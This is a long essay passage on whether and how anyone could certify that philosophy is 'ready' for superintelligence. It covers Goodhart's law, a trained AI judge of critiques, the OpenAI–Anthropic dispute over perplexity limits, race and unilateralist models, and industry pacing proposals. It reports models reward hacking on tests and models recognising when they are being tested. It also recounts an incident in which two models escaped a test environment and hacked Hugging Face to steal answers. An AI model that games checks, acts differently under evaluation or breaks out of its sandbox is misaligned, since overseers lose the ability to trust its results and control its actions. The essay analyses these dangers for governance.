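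Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of a measure by a developer or an AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes it as unlikely in the models of 2022, which were too weak to devise such strategies. Today's models often find ways to pass a check without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan tested for it in 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. The best rates are low, but Gray Swan could tell when a model had cheated on these tasks, and it might not be able to on a philosophical question.

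### A judge trained on experts' ratings

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI to judge philosophical arguments instead. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an attempt to train such a judge on the expert ratings in Cooper and colleagues' LMCA dataset. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rate each critique with a single digit without reasoning first.

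One set of critiques kept out of the training data included 100 nearly worthless ones, which experts had rated 0.1 or less out of 1. AI models had written 58 of these and people had written 42. Before training, the judge gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of those by models and 10% of those by people, or about 17 and 4 critiques. With counts this small the exact percentages are uncertain, but the judge clearly rated both groups too highly.

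The researchers suggest two explanations for the difference. The judge may have taken the fluent, confident style of AI writing as a sign of quality, which would be causal Goodhart. Or the dataset may be the cause, because Cooper and colleagues had used other AI judges to filter the model-written critiques, so the bad ones that remained were partly those that AI judges tend to overrate. That would be regressional Goodhart, though the researchers think the filtering was too weak to have had a large effect.

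After training, the judge gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a rating that high. Across all the tests, training closed about half the gap between the original judge and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the judge had not just memorized particular phrases, though it might still rely on some superficial feature that rewording keeps. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first but improved in the one case where the researchers tried longer training.

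The gains came mostly from recognizing bad critiques, which would be useful to a certifier. But a certifier would also need to tell good philosophy from excellent philosophy, and there is less evidence that training helped with that.

The researchers want to use judges like this one to train other AIs, rewarding them for arguments that the judge rates highly. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, since there are probably many ways to exploit a judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better. This is plausible because the untrained version of the judge gave top marks to 21 of the worthless critiques, even though nobody had written them to fool this particular judge. An AI in training would produce thousands of arguments and learn from those rated highly. Some of those arguments would be bad in ways that the judge's few hundred training examples hadn't prepared it for.

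### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue about a measure for deciding when AI development should slow down. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes using perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its perplexity is low if it tends to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

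OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss because developers measure it at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's own code, this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving important open problems in mathematics. Assuming the standard natural logarithm, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

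Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not define "well enough" or specify how to measure it or who would verify it. So even if everyone accepted the measurements behind the limits, developers would still need someone to certify that they understood and could monitor AI well enough to cross them.

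Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise a limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgment.

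Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when they practice tasks and receive rewards for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

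| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he cited Goodhart's law. He also objects that developers held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to misbehave.

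Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one and also wants to use other measurements. Kaplan wants several measures too, including general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

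### Why philosophical measures are more exposed

Kaplan worries about developers making a strong model look weak. A company that wanted a verdict of readiness would have to make a weak model look strong, which is fairly hard to do when the measure is perplexity. A model can score better on unfamiliar text only by getting better at prediction, unless the text has leaked into its training data. But an AI can get a higher score from philosophers by learning what they like.

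Perplexity can also be checked against a known answer, because the next token is in the text. Developers know roughly how it relates to other abilities because they have trained many models and seen what each could do. Nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence with good or bad philosophy, so nobody can check whether a high score on any philosophical test goes with a good outcome.

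People are also less likely to discover gaming in philosophy than in tests of capability. If a company hid how capable a model was, the model's users would eventually notice, but if an AI persuaded its raters to accept a false theory of value, they would think the AI had excellent judgment.

Even perplexity leaves room for argument. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with how a model divides text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration may be an artifact of measurement, though he doubts this himself. OpenAI could at least test Ord's suspicion by measuring its models again on more text.

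### The panel, the list and the meaning of "solved"

Developers could also influence the verdict by choosing panel members, without changing any scores. Suppose a panel of nine philosophers decides by majority vote, and 30% of qualified philosophers think humanity is ready. With all nine members drawn at random, the chance of a favorable majority is about 10%. If a developer picks three supporters and the other six are drawn at random, only two of those six have to agree, and the chance rises to about 58%.

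Panel packing can look like an effort to ensure competence. A rule that members must have worked with the most advanced AI would favor people who have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. A rule that only decision theorists may vote would favor causal decision theory, since they are much less likely than other philosophers to choose one box in Newcomb's problem. Both rules are defensible, so an outsider could not easily tell whether someone had chosen them to influence the outcome.

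The list of problems is just as easy to manipulate. If philosophers have solved four problems out of ten, the list is 40% complete. Someone could split each solved problem into five smaller ones, which would raise the figure to 20 out of 26, or 77%, without any new philosophical work. A company might also try to remove hard problems from the list by arguing that what the two copies should do is a question for engineers, or that the consciousness of insects has nothing to do with its product. Critics could lower the percentage by splitting up the unsolved problems.

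People can also change what "solved" means. For the two copies, "solved" could mean that philosophers know the right answer, that most specialists accept one, or that the developer has chosen a decision theory and written down its reasons. The developer could do the last of these in a week. Such changes need not be dishonest, since people who relax a standard often believe the old one was unrealistic. The academies had reasons for replacing "broad societal consensus" with public participation.

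OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is a precedent for replacing a hard question with an easier one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to documents described in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check that, but a company could earn the money with systems that don't meet the charter's definition, or fail to earn it with systems that do.

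A developer that sets its own standard can redefine it privately. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the start of pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as finished. The critic believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But a company would face no similar risk for claiming that it had thought enough about consciousness.

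### Remedies and their limits

Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training an AI on them, but the AI could still learn the raters' tastes from their published work. In LMCA, these are mostly one person's tastes, because Cooper has rated nearly every critique. A certifier who allowed repeated attempts would also reward luck. If a developer submitted 20 equally competent versions of an AI, the best score would be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations of measurement error above their true level. The certifier could allow only one attempt a year, but would still have to keep the questions from the public, who might reasonably want to see them before accepting the verdict.

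An AI might also realize that it is taking a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at spotting artificial situations. Surprisingly, some models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more in real use than in the tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test results remain useful for comparing models. But a certifier would have to decide whether a particular AI is good enough, which is harder than deciding which of two is better.

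Using several measures makes regressional Goodhart much weaker if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, an AI that scored 4 on one test had an expected competence of 2. If it averaged 4 on four such tests with independent errors, its expected competence would be 3.2. But if half the variation in each test's error came from a shared source, the figure would be about 2.5, and no number of tests could raise it above 2.7. Tests of philosophy probably share errors, because philosophers trained in the same tradition write and grade them. A certifier would therefore gain more by adding one test designed by Confucian philosophers than by adding ten more designed by analytic philosophers.

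Adversarial reviewers look for mistakes that the developer has missed or hidden. A government could pay a team for every serious flaw it found in the case for readiness, and OpenAI already uses AI agents to provoke bad behavior in its models. This could work well if a developer had shortened the list of problems, because the reviewers would be paid for finding what was missing. But somebody has to decide which objections are serious. Reviewers paid for objections will produce many, and AI judges can be too lenient in assessing them. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as human raters did. Philosophers can nearly always find some objection, so a rule that reviewers must have no objections left would almost never be satisfied.

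The certifier could limit redefinition by fixing the meaning of "solved" in advance and counting doubtful cases as unsolved. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take this approach to a related problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and they expect companies to relabel their work to escape the restriction. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. The equivalent for philosophy would be to count every problem as unsolved. No developer could game that measure, but it would be useless.

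Letting opponents appoint some of the judges is probably the best protection against a packed panel. In many commercial arbitrations, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If supporters and opponents of superintelligence did this, the developer's allies could not outvote everyone else, and at least one judge would have a reason to insist on the hard problems. But the third judge would usually decide the outcome, so both sides would look for someone who seemed neutral but leaned their way. A developer might also arrange for a mild critic to speak for the opponents. If the rules required all three judges to agree, an opponent who thought nobody should ever build superintelligence could block certification forever.

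Opponents could instead choose the test questions and add problems to the list, while judges appointed by neither side gave the verdict. An opponent could then expose a weakness in the case for readiness but could not veto it. This would do little about extremal Goodhart, because once people could no longer follow an AI's philosophy, the developer's critics would be no better than its supporters at judging whether a high score still meant anything.

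## What competing developers would do with the decision

A developer can declare readiness too early even if it applies every test honestly. Suppose a company's leaders believe that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of making a grave philosophical error permanent, and that ten more years of philosophy would cut the chance to 5%. They think their main rival is careless and put the chance at 40% if the rival builds it first. If q is the probability that the rival succeeds within the ten years, the risk from waiting is 0.05(1 − q) + 0.4q, which exceeds 20% when q is above about 43%. Above that threshold, leaders who cared only about humanity's future would build at once, and they could sincerely say that philosophy was as ready as it was going to get. The rival's leaders may believe the same things about this company.

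### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

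Armstrong and colleagues had accidents in mind, but a permanent philosophical error could also count as a disaster, and time spent on philosophy as a precaution. They look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level s. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises this risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team's own risk-taking can only cause a disaster if it wins.

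The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. A smaller lead can therefore reduce how cautious the leading team is.

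Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that spent its whole lead on philosophy would have a year at most for it, and Dai expects the work on metaphilosophy alone to take decades.

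With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity e cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But good intentions don't necessarily reduce enmity in this sense. The leaders in the opening example had no selfish wish to win, yet they dreaded the rival's success because they distrusted its judgment. To lower e, they would have to believe the rival would handle the philosophical questions about as well as they would.

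The result about information is awkward for a certifier, who would presumably want to publish how far each company had progressed. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. No company could rely on a rival's promise to slow down without some way to check it.

The teams in this race also know exactly how much risk they are taking, but a team that skipped work on philosophy would not know what it had risked. That makes the work easier to skip than a test of whether an AI can escape.

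### How one mistaken developer could decide for everyone

Even if the developers are not racing and all want what is best for humanity, they could still go ahead too soon, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If philosophy is not ready, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one of them proceeds. With ten developers, the chance is about 65%. To keep it below 5% with five developers, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

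The developers' mistakes probably would not be independent, since their employees move between companies and read the same arguments. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance that any of them wrongly proceeded would be only 10%, but their agreement that philosophy was ready would be no more reassuring than one developer's opinion. Repeated judgments would raise the chance. If the five judged afresh every year, with independent errors, it would reach 79% within three years.

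Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers could pool their evidence and arguments, although they might still disagree afterward. A developer could also correct for the curse on its own, by asking how much it should trust its own judgment if every other developer disagreed. In one of their examples, a single agent should act if it estimates any net benefit, but each of four agents should act only if the net benefit it estimates is at least one standard deviation of the estimation error.

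The remaining remedy is to defer to a group. If the five developers decided by majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong at once for the decision to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 1%. There is a precedent in American microbiologists' agreement in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. But the microbiologists waited less than a year and knew what they were waiting for.

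Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be biased, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Someone who thinks humanity needs another century of philosophy is unlikely to found a company to build superintelligence, and so would not get a vote. Requiring unanimity would produce the opposite error. If philosophy really were ready and each of five voters independently had a 10% chance of wrongly denying it, the chance that at least one blocked the project would be 41%.

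*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their principle. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. But they say that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

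Tolerating mavericks is a good policy where a society can survive their mistakes and learn from them, but the objection is weaker when nobody can undo the act. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Premature superintelligence would be more like the rabbits than the leak.

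### When it pays to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that halting the race may be in governments' own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 Statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In their analysis, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, whichever of them causes it. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner was racing, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner had paused.

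Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so that W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one secretly races, its chance of winning rises to 82% (assuming little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence), and it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If both states consider a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C > 1.6), this payoff is less than 0.5 and neither gains by breaking the pause.

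If the other state is already racing, pausing looks worse than racing, because the state that pauses will probably lose and may suffer the catastrophe anyway. Pausing becomes the better choice only when C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, so what happens depends on whether each state trusts the other.

The general condition for keeping to a mutual pause is

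C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

where s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes the race more a matter of luck, so cutting corners gains less. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers the bar.

| Two evenly matched states | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
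|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A large lead can give the two states different interests. If one state would win 95% of the time when both make the same choice, it does best to pause whatever the other does, as long as C, the harm from a catastrophe, is above zero. The trailing state would keep racing until C reached about 3.9, because its only real chance of winning is to cut corners.

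With W at 1 and C at 0, the payoffs match those of Armstrong and colleagues at full enmity. The result is therefore more hopeful mainly because a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Extinction surely is, and a government that considered it even ten times as bad as winning was good would pause in every row of the table.

But governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite growing concern since 2023, including open letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and new government institutes to study AI safety. More recent signs are mixed. When President Trump signed an accord with AI companies in September 2026, he said of the race that "you're probably not going to have a second place", which in the model amounts to believing that W is close to 1 (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

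Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real states can change their minds during the race, more than two may take part, and elections may matter more to a government than the national interest. The researchers expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain.

For philosophical readiness, the most important assumption is that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause only cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, because philosophers made some progress but not enough, and a racing state kept the same advantage in speed, then a mutual pause in the first row of the table would be stable only if C were above about 6, instead of 1.6. The case for pausing out of self-interest therefore depends on people using the time well. It also depends on leaders knowing that there is a philosophical danger, but the concern Roussel and colleagues document is about losing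 control of AI or human extinction.

### What developers have promised

A developer could try to commit itself by announcing in advance what would make it stop. Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most could do much better by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

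Stelling and colleagues think a framework should commit a company to pausing development or deployment if it can't bring its controls up to the required level. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company did that, they could all relax their standards together without any of them appearing to fall behind. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without a clear justification.

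Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company that promised only to "consider" a pause could comply without pausing. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company may be more careful in practice. But outsiders have little other evidence for predicting what it will do.

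The frameworks also do little to address philosophical questions. They concentrate on categories chosen beforehand, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified risks. A framework like that has no procedure for discovering that a model relies on a mistaken theory of value. Even for loss of control, a much more familiar danger, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

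An incident in July 2026 shows that when a developer judges its own threshold, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has followed its own rule. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if its models reached a risk level it calls "critical". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. OpenAI restricted the unreleased model involved and paused some of its work on advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

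### The appeals for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explained that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, and a third party's support when the time came.

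Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the same game that the two copies of an AI face. Each copy can treat its own choice as strong evidence of what the other will do, but companies with different leaders and investors have much less reason to do so. Even an executive who accepted evidential decision theory might therefore not want to slow down first.

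In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, only days earlier. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
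2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should slow the pace and promised to admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

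Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Dai asks advocates of a pause a similar question about how they would use the time, but he wants humans to spend it fixing flaws such as their weakness at philosophy. Amodei mainly wants the time for alignment research, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also welcomes more time for public deliberation, which is closer to what Dai wants.

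On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and none of the four promises sets a condition under which a company would stop development. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". A future federal rule about when companies may build "super intelligence" could therefore seem to cover an ordinary chatbot.

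*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, went further and outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main provisions. The government could block models that failed independent tests. A powerful new model could not help develop its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, which is the provision most like a certificate of readiness. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

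For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that the most dangerous capabilities are six model generations away. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

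### Wanting a judge or wanting to choose one

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, thinks the companies are seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far in front that they need nobody's permission, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it.

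Sacks is right that either OpenAI or Anthropic could stop tomorrow, but the lead he describes may not be large. Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18, and said the last ranked first on an independent index of coding ability. Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending they need an exemption from antitrust law. But that law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a promise by the two companies not to build superintelligence could be such an agreement.

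Other critics look at who would do the judging. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR, a nonprofit Amodei favors for the role, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It predicts that strict rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), Sacks says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both want a regulator modeled on FINRA, the body through which American securities firms regulate themselves. Sacks calls its independence from government a "fig leaf" and expects the regulator to be slow and captured.

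The best evidence that Anthropic wants to influence how it is judged is a leaked draft of a federal bill that it had given to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz quotes the company's defense of the draft in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to go to a federal court with an independent evaluator's support. The government's failure to object would have counted as permission, as it did under the 1938 drug law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out Amodei's newest ideas about pacing and that the company would revise it to leave the states more power.

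Anthropic has accepted some costs, which is evidence of its sincerity. *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that in June Gary Marcus dismissed the company's talk of slowing down as "cost-free" rhetoric before a stock offering. Since then, Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. That makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, but it also suggests that companies could afford longer delays.

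The proposed rules would also apply mainly to the most advanced developers, so they would be poorly suited to protecting those developers from small competitors. A start-up would face the rules only once it caught up, although by then the older companies might have helped to write them.

Both readings are probably partly true. A company that fears its rivals has good reason to want a judge whose decisions bind everyone, and Amodei's November proposals would bind Anthropic more tightly than its own draft bill would. But the leaders in the opening example, who trusted their own philosophy more than their rival's, would also trust themselves more than their rival to choose the judge. Even without cynical motives, they could end up with a certifier who shared their views.

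People don't have to settle the question of motives before preparing for a slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take the employees' warnings seriously but remain uncertain about them. They recommend that the United States prepare now, with policies it would regret little if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated.

The choice of judge would matter more for philosophy than for the subjects these appeals cover. Even a friendly evaluator would find it hard to overlook a model that had hacked into another company, because the victim would have records of it. If a friendly panel of philosophers ruled that the two copies should cooperate, there would be no such records to check the ruling against. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would check how well models are aligned and whether companies keep their safety commitments. METR and Accenture might do that well,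 but neither has special competence in decision theory.

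## Whether a vague standard means never, or whenever builders choose

Even if everyone accepted the same judge, the judge would still have to apply a standard that nobody has made precise. Someone could argue that this makes the whole idea hopeless:

1. "Philosophy is ready" is a vague standard.
2. Nobody ever plainly meets a vague standard, because an objector can always say that more work remains.
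3. If nobody plainly meets the standard, the certifier gives no verdict and the default rule decides.
4. If the default is "stop", nobody may ever build superintelligence.
5. If the default is "go", the builders choose when to build it.
6. So a demand for philosophical readiness amounts to either a permanent ban or no restriction at all.

If this is right, the only decision that matters is who sets the default, and progress in philosophy makes no difference.

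Premise 1 is hard to deny. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called metaphilosophy "so hopelessly broad" that people reach it by thinking hard enough about any problem. Dai has suggested the narrower condition that a first pause end only after people have learned to build aligned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy. People might meet that condition, but "competent" is vague too.

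Premise 2 is false as a general claim. "Tall" is vague, since no exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but a seven-foot man is plainly tall. US law requires nuclear reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public and does not define the phrase, yet regulators have licensed more than a hundred reactors.

The premise is more plausible for philosophy, mainly because nobody can check whether the problems on a list have been solved, however precise the list is, rather than because the standard is vague. A claim can be precise and still uncheckable, such as "The number of grains of sand on this beach is even." A more precise definition of readiness would therefore not be enough to defeat the argument.

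### How a pause could become permanent

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that some AI risks probably require a pause of several decades. In July 2026 a critic objected on Dai's page that the goal was either impossible or in most cases out of reach without superintelligence. The critic worried that people would define the problem as solving everything, find no solution, and use that to justify very costly policies such as a pause without showing why the problem was so important. The critic wanted a much narrower aim. People will go on disagreeing about morality, the critic thought, but philosophy and politics together might still capture 80% or 90% of the future's possible value, partly through deals between people with different values.

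Another participant had reservations about Dai's approach but defended the research, arguing that existing plans and people's ways of judging them might be badly mistaken, so somebody should look for alternatives. The participant asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many, and argued that narrowing the question too early would lead people back to the plans they were trying to escape. The critic agreed that some people should work on metaphilosophy.

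This reply is a good defense of research, which can continue indefinitely without stopping anyone from doing anything else, but it does not justify halting an industry until the research is finished. The critic's objection is strong against a pause that ends only when philosophers have solved everything, and much weaker against one with a modest condition such as Dai's. The critic's 90% figure also depends on philosophy, because someone who is wrong about which beings matter could lose most of the future's value while believing they had secured 90% of it.

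The long reflection has no stated end either. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker suggests there may be no answer for it to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues that some good values exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens broad participation in politics, while Sparta had kings, an aristocracy and compulsory military service. No society could have the virtues of both. Stocker adds that people who debated the best society for 10,000 years might come to value the debate for its own sake and never want to stop.

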